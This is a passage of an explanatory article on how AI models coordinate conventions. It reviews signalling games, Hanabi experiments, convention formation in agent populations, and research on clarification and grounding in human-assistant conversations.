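| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |

These models show the same pattern as self-play agents, although nobody trained them on the game. The figures in the middle column are rough because each model wrote only six programs, which made three pairs. They still show that some models are inconsistent from one attempt to the next. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were consistent, but that didn't help when their programs were paired with those of other models.

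Rather than choosing arbitrarily, many of the programs put each set of items in order and matched first with first, but their orders differed. Some listed "on" before "off", so a lit bulb meant a cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so an unlit bulb meant a cat. Alphabetical order can also fail if the partners read the rules in different languages, because "cat" comes before "dog" but the German "Hund" comes before "Katze".

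In a ten-round version of the game, Alice signals with a square or a circle to tell Bob whether to pull a blue or a red lever. Grok 4.1 Fast matched the square with blue because the instructions listed both first. Gemini 3 Pro chose alphabetical order as the most objective focal point, so it matched the circle with blue. DeepSeek V3.2 used the square for "same lever as last time" and the circle for "the other lever". Each code works if both players use it, but the three are incompatible with one another. Schelling's subjects did well because they found the same things conspicuous. These models mostly reasoned that something must be conspicuous, but they settled on different things.

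The same trouble arises in another game, where two players have to pass each other in a tunnel with room for only one in the middle. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program in which the player heading right gives way, and GPT-5.2 wrote one in which that player has priority. If Opus's program controls the player heading right and GPT's controls the other, both wait. With the roles reversed, both go and block each other. Hayler and colleagues modelled the game on a video of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each yielding to the other.

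### When labels help

Names and descriptions can still be useful if they lead every model to the same choice. In a small card game, the first player can signal which of two cards they hold by choosing A or C. The pair can score 10 if the second player understands the signal, but may score 0 if not. A safe option scores 8. The codes "A for card 1, C for card 2" and the reverse are equally good, so methods that ignore labels choose the safe option. Programs written by different models averaged 9.53 because nearly all of them chose the first code, which follows alphabetical order.

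In the original version of this game, the payoffs make the reverse code the only one that always earns 10. Pairs of different models averaged only 6.48, because some models followed the payoffs while others followed the alphabet. The labels that had helped in the other version therefore hurt coordination here.

The strongest evidence that models share human habits comes from a guessing game called Hint-Guess. The hinter knows which card in the guesser's hand is the target and must indicate it by showing a card from their own hand. Suppose the guesser holds a 1A and a 2B, the hinter holds a 1A and a 3C, and the target is the 2B. Showing the 1A would suggest the guesser's 1A, so the hinter shows the 3C, and the guesser infers that the target is the 2B. People reason like this without agreeing on it beforehand.

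Hayler and colleagues paired Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast with one another in a game of hints and guesses. In the three simpler kinds of situation, every hint was the one a person would be expected to give, and every guess was right. In the hardest kind, 94 per cent of hints were humanlike and 92 per cent of guesses were right. On randomly dealt hands, the models matched the human average of 0.75 from an earlier study. No people took part in the new games, so the results show that the models' habits resemble people's but don't show that the models work well with people.

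The mistakes were also ones that people would rarely make. In one game, the target card was a 1B, and the hinter had a 1B and showed it. GPT-5.4, the guesser, also held a 1B but guessed the 1A, because it had worked out an elaborate code for distinguishing as many targets as possible, in which a 1B stood for something else. Programs did much worse at Hint-Guess than models choosing their own moves, because the programs relied on sorted lists and positions instead of the resemblance between cards.

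### One hint, two readings

Hayler and colleagues also had models play a reduced version of Hanabi, with three colours, ranks from 1 to 3, three hint tokens and a single life. Most failures came from one player assuming a convention that the other did not follow. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had already played the yellow 1. GPT-5.2 then held these cards, which only Gemini could see:

| Position | Card | Earlier hint |
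|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yellow 2 | None |
| 1 | Yellow 3 | None |
| 2 | Green 2 | None |
| 3 | Yellow 1, now useless | "1" |
| 4 | Red 1, playable | None |

Gemini hinted "1" to get GPT-5.2 to play the red 1. The hint touched positions 3 and 4. Gemini reasoned that GPT-5.2 already had position 3 identified as a 1, so the hint would give it information about position 4. Gemini's reasoning did not address how GPT-5.2 might interpret the hint about position 3.

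GPT-5.2 reasoned that a partner who hinted at 1s after the yellow 1 was on the table must mean 1s that could still be played. This is the H-Group's good-touch rule, under which both hinted cards were safe to play. GPT-5.2 played the older one, which was a second yellow 1 and therefore useless. The team lost its only life and scored 0.

GPT-5.2 knew the convention and applied it, but had no evidence that Gemini was following it. Gemini didn't use the convention, and its reasoning doesn't show whether it knew it. Asking Gemini to explain the convention would show this, but even a perfect explanation would not have saved the game. GPT-5.2 also assumed that the older card should come first, which Gemini had not anticipated.

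Either player could have prevented the loss. GPT-5.2's partner could have hinted "red", which would have touched only the red 1. GPT-5.2 could have compared the two hints. The second added only that position 4 was a 1, which points to the newer card whether or not both players accept the good-touch rule.

DeepSeek-R1's results with the human proxies support the same conclusion. Describing the H-Group's conventions raised its average score in two-player games, but it still scored no points in at least half its games.

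### Seventeen models at Hanabi

In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models in the full game, with teams of two to five. Each model played 40 games with copies of itself. A team that lost all its lives kept its points, so the scoring was more lenient than in the human-proxy challenge.

The models received information in three ways. The minimal version described the visible cards and what earlier hints had directly revealed. The fuller version listed every colour and rank each card could still be, and included general strategy advice and an instruction to calculate probabilities before moving. In the third, the models had to track the game themselves, using notes they wrote on their previous turn.

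When given minimal information about Hanabi, models trained to reason at length, such as o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, generally scored above 13 out of 25, while the others scored below 10. Adding more information, including good advice about the game, raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average by about 2.9 points and o4-mini's by only 0.6. But it lowered the scores of nearly all the models that don't reason at length, including Grok-3 by 3.9 points and Claude Sonnet 3.7 by 4.1.

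A smaller test suggests that even a reasoning model may need prompting to use the information it is given. Grok-3-mini played the same five-player deal ten times under each of several prompts. Its average score was 14.5 with a prompt that listed the possible cards, taken from earlier research, and 15.4 when the researchers removed the list. When they restored the list and told the model to calculate with it, the average rose to 16.1. Because the test used only one deal, these differences could easily be noise.

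The best models averaged 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. When the models had to keep their own notes, they scored lower than in the fuller version: o3 lost about 1.2 points, Grok-3-mini 2.1, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 3.7 each. This matters for conventions because a player who loses track of what the partner knows can't tell how the partner will take a hint.

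The models also developed different styles from the same instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took risks until it had lost two lives and then became cautious, while Grok-3-mini consistently avoided losing lives. When Ramesh and colleagues put one Grok-3-mini in teams of o4-minis, the mixed teams still scored between the all-Grok-3-mini and all-o4-mini teams. In five-player teams, the one Grok-3-mini, which was the stronger player, added about 1.7 points.

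By contrast, the self-play Hanabi agents' scores collapsed when they played with one another. But the two models didn't necessarily share conventions. Players who rely mainly on the literal content of hints have less to misunderstand, as the level-1 off-belief agents showed. The result also comes from only one pair of models, and the lenient scoring would hide some of the failures that Hayler and colleagues saw in their one-life games.

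### What fine-tuning added

Ramesh and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, on records of larger models playing. Imitating the play of o3 and Grok-3-mini raised its score by about 21 per cent. The small model began to hint at 1s early in the game and play them, which it had rarely done before.

Reinforcement learning helped much more. The researchers had another model rate the possible moves in games played by o3, and rewarded the small model for choosing well. With the fuller information, its average rose from about 4.8 points to 12.3. When it kept its own notes, its average rose by 6.6 points to about 8.3, roughly three points behind o4-mini.

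The trained model also improved at a game it had not practised. Ten players each propose a number without seeing the others' proposals, and learn only whether the total is too high or too low. Teams of the trained model hit the target in about 72 per cent of games, compared with about 61 per cent for teams of the original model. So the training seems to have taught something more general than Hanabi. But each team consisted of copies of the same model, and the Hanabi records came from models playing with each other. A model trained this way has learned to play more like o3, which makes it a better partner for people only to the extent that o3 plays like them.

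### Instructions that discourage private codes

Hayler and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, a short set of instructions that every developer could add to their agents' prompts. Under these instructions, a model should not use a signal if another would have served equally well, or rely on roles that the players could swap. This approach resembles Other-Play, but it is stated in ordinary language and does not use a list of the game's symmetries.

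The instructions worked every time in the cat-and-dog game. When Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 played one another with them, every pairing averaged exactly 5 points because Alice always removed the wall. Each pairing played only five games, but the scores did not vary. Giving the models worked examples from other games was much less reliable.

Elsewhere, the instructions made models too cautious. Programs had done well in the card game where everyone chose the alphabetical code, but with the instructions their average score between different models fell from 9.53 to 7.10, below the score for the safe option. In the ten-round signalling game, Grok 4.1 Fast had averaged 95.8 points out of 100 when paired with a copy of itself. With the instructions, it revealed the answer every time and scored 50. The instructions also did not improve scores in the reduced version of Hanabi.

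In the ten-round game, the players learn the right answer after each round, so they can settle on a code as they go. Hayler and colleagues also tried a version in which Alice presses a button without seeing which signal it sends, which rules out any code based on names. Grok 4.1 Fast still averaged 82 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 77, far above the 50 points that players get by always revealing. Models that fail to coordinate when they first meet can therefore sometimes work out a convention within a few rounds, at least with a copy of themselves. A person who uses the same assistant every day might also benefit, provided that the assistant remembers earlier exchanges.

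### Conventions within a population

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied how such conventions spread. They randomly paired agents within populations of 24. Each agent in a pair chose a name from a list of ten letters, and both gained points if their choices matched and lost them if they didn't. Each agent could see the results of its last five meetings, but its instructions didn't mention that it was part of a larger group.

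At first, most pairs failed to match. Then one letter became more common until every agent used it. This happened with all four models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1). All but Llama 2 reached agreement within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing among all 26 letters.

The winning letter depended on more than chance. When the list included the whole alphabet, the agents settled on A because most of them preferred it from the start. But a group could also favour one name even if its members had shown no preference in their first meeting. In a test with the names M and Q, agents almost always kept a name that had just worked and dropped one that had just failed. By the third meeting, they treated the two names differently. After one mixed history, they chose M 85 per cent of the time, but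 after the same history with the letters swapped, they chose Q only 45 per cent. Small differences like this accumulated until the whole group used the favoured name.

A large enough minority that always used another name could overturn an established convention. The size required depended on the model and on the name, since replacing a favoured name took more agents. Earlier experiments with people had found a threshold of about 25 per cent.

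These populations contained no people, and Ashery and colleagues say they did not treat the models as stand-ins for human participants. The experiment shows that agents can reach a convention among themselves without anyone planning it. A person who joined later would have to learn that convention, just as an unfamiliar agent had to cope with six copies of DORA in Diplomacy. Matching letters is much easier than most shared work because each agent immediately sees what its partner chose and whether it matched. In an office, by contrast, nobody may notice for weeks that an agent has changed how it labels files.

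### Checking that the other person understood

People in conversation ask what the other person meant, repeat things back and correct mistakes as they go, so they don't have to rely on guesses about conventions. Linguists call this process grounding because it builds common ground between the speakers.

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, 2025) measured grounding in logs of conversations between people and OpenAI models, taken from Bing Chat and the public WildChat collection. They compared these with conversations in which a person played the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled each message by its function in the conversation, and its labels agreed reasonably well with the researchers' own on a small sample.

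| Share of messages | Conversations with models | Conversations with a human assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User asks for or gives clarification | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant asks for or gives clarification | 2% | 2% |
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| Assistant answers more than the user asked | 45% | 5% |

The paper's headline finding, that models were three times less likely than people to clarify, compares the models with their users. The human assistants clarified just as rarely as the models, so a low rate doesn't in itself show that an assistant is doing badly. The human assistants and the models differed in how often users had to repair a misunderstanding afterwards, for example by explaining that they wanted JavaScript and not Python. The human assistants may have had clearer requests, and Shaikh and colleagues warn that differences in the tasks make direct comparisons difficult.

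The difference in follow-up questions is more convincing. Users asked roughly 16 times as many as the models did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. Models also tended to acknowledge requests readily, which can make it seem that they have understood when they haven't.

Misunderstandings clustered in WildChat. Twelve per cent of conversations began with a message in which the user was dealing with a failure, and after one such message, the chance that the next would be another rose to 30 per cent. About 11 per cent of sessions by returning users were new attempts at something they had asked for within the previous half hour. The clustering doesn't prove that early misunderstandings cause later ones, since a difficult task could produce both. Researchers could find out whether a clarifying question would have helped only by randomly assigning people to assistants that do or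 don't ask one.

### When a question is worth the interruption

Asking has a cost as well. Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to "remove the old login code", which might or might not include the functions behind the login page. To use invented numbers, a wrong guess takes 30 minutes to find and undo, and a question costs the programmer 3 minutes of interrupted work. If q is the probability that the agent would guess wrong, it should ask when

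30q > 3

or when q is above 10 per cent. An agent that asked ten questions with a 2 per cent risk behind each would cost the programmer 30 minutes to save an expected 6.

Whether an agent should stop to ask a question can depend on timing. If the programmer has gone to lunch and won't reply for an hour, waiting is worse than even a certain mistake. The agent would do better to make the change in a way that is easy to reverse and say which interpretation of the request it chose. Asking before the programmer leaves would be better still.

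The difficult part is estimating q. In the cat-and-dog game, Alice could give up 5 points to remove all doubt, which was equivalent to asking a question. The models often skipped this option because they were too sure that Bob would understand the light. A coding agent that is equally sure of its interpretation will not ask, even when the interruption would be minor.

Shaikh and colleagues therefore built a test of whether models ask questions selectively. It contains about 1,800 requests from real logs, and most leading models of the time did poorly on it. They also trained a separate model to predict from the first request whether the conversation would need clarification or follow-up, so that they could prompt the assistant to ask only when a question was likely to matter.

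When a request was unclear, the models in their logs usually wrote a long answer that covered several possibilities instead. This takes the user some extra time to read but doesn't interrupt anybody. A coding agent can do this less easily, because it has to leave the programmer's files in a single state.
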